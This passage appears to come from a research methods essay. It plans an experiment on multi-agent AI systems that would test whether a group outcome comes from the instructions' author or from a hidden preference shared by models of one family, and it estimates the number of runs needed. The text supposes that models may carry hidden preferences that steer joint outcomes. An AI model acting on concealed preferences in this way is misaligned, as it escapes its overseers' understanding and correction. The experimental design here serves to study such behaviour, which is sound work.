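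The system's organisation includes the instructions that tell the models how to work together. If an outcome disappears when researchers reword those instructions, it may have come from the person who wrote them. The replacement models would also have to come from several families, because one family could share the original models' hidden preference and keep producing an outcome that another family would not.

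Such an experiment would be large but feasible for short tasks. Researchers would need about 390 independent runs of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between one that reaches an outcome 60 percent of the time and one that reaches it 50 percent of the time. Thirty systems would take almost 12,000 runs before any blocking or rewording. Researchers could reduce the number of runs by testing all thirty systems on a small set of tasks and repeating only the comparisons in which a mixed group falls outside the range of the clone groups.
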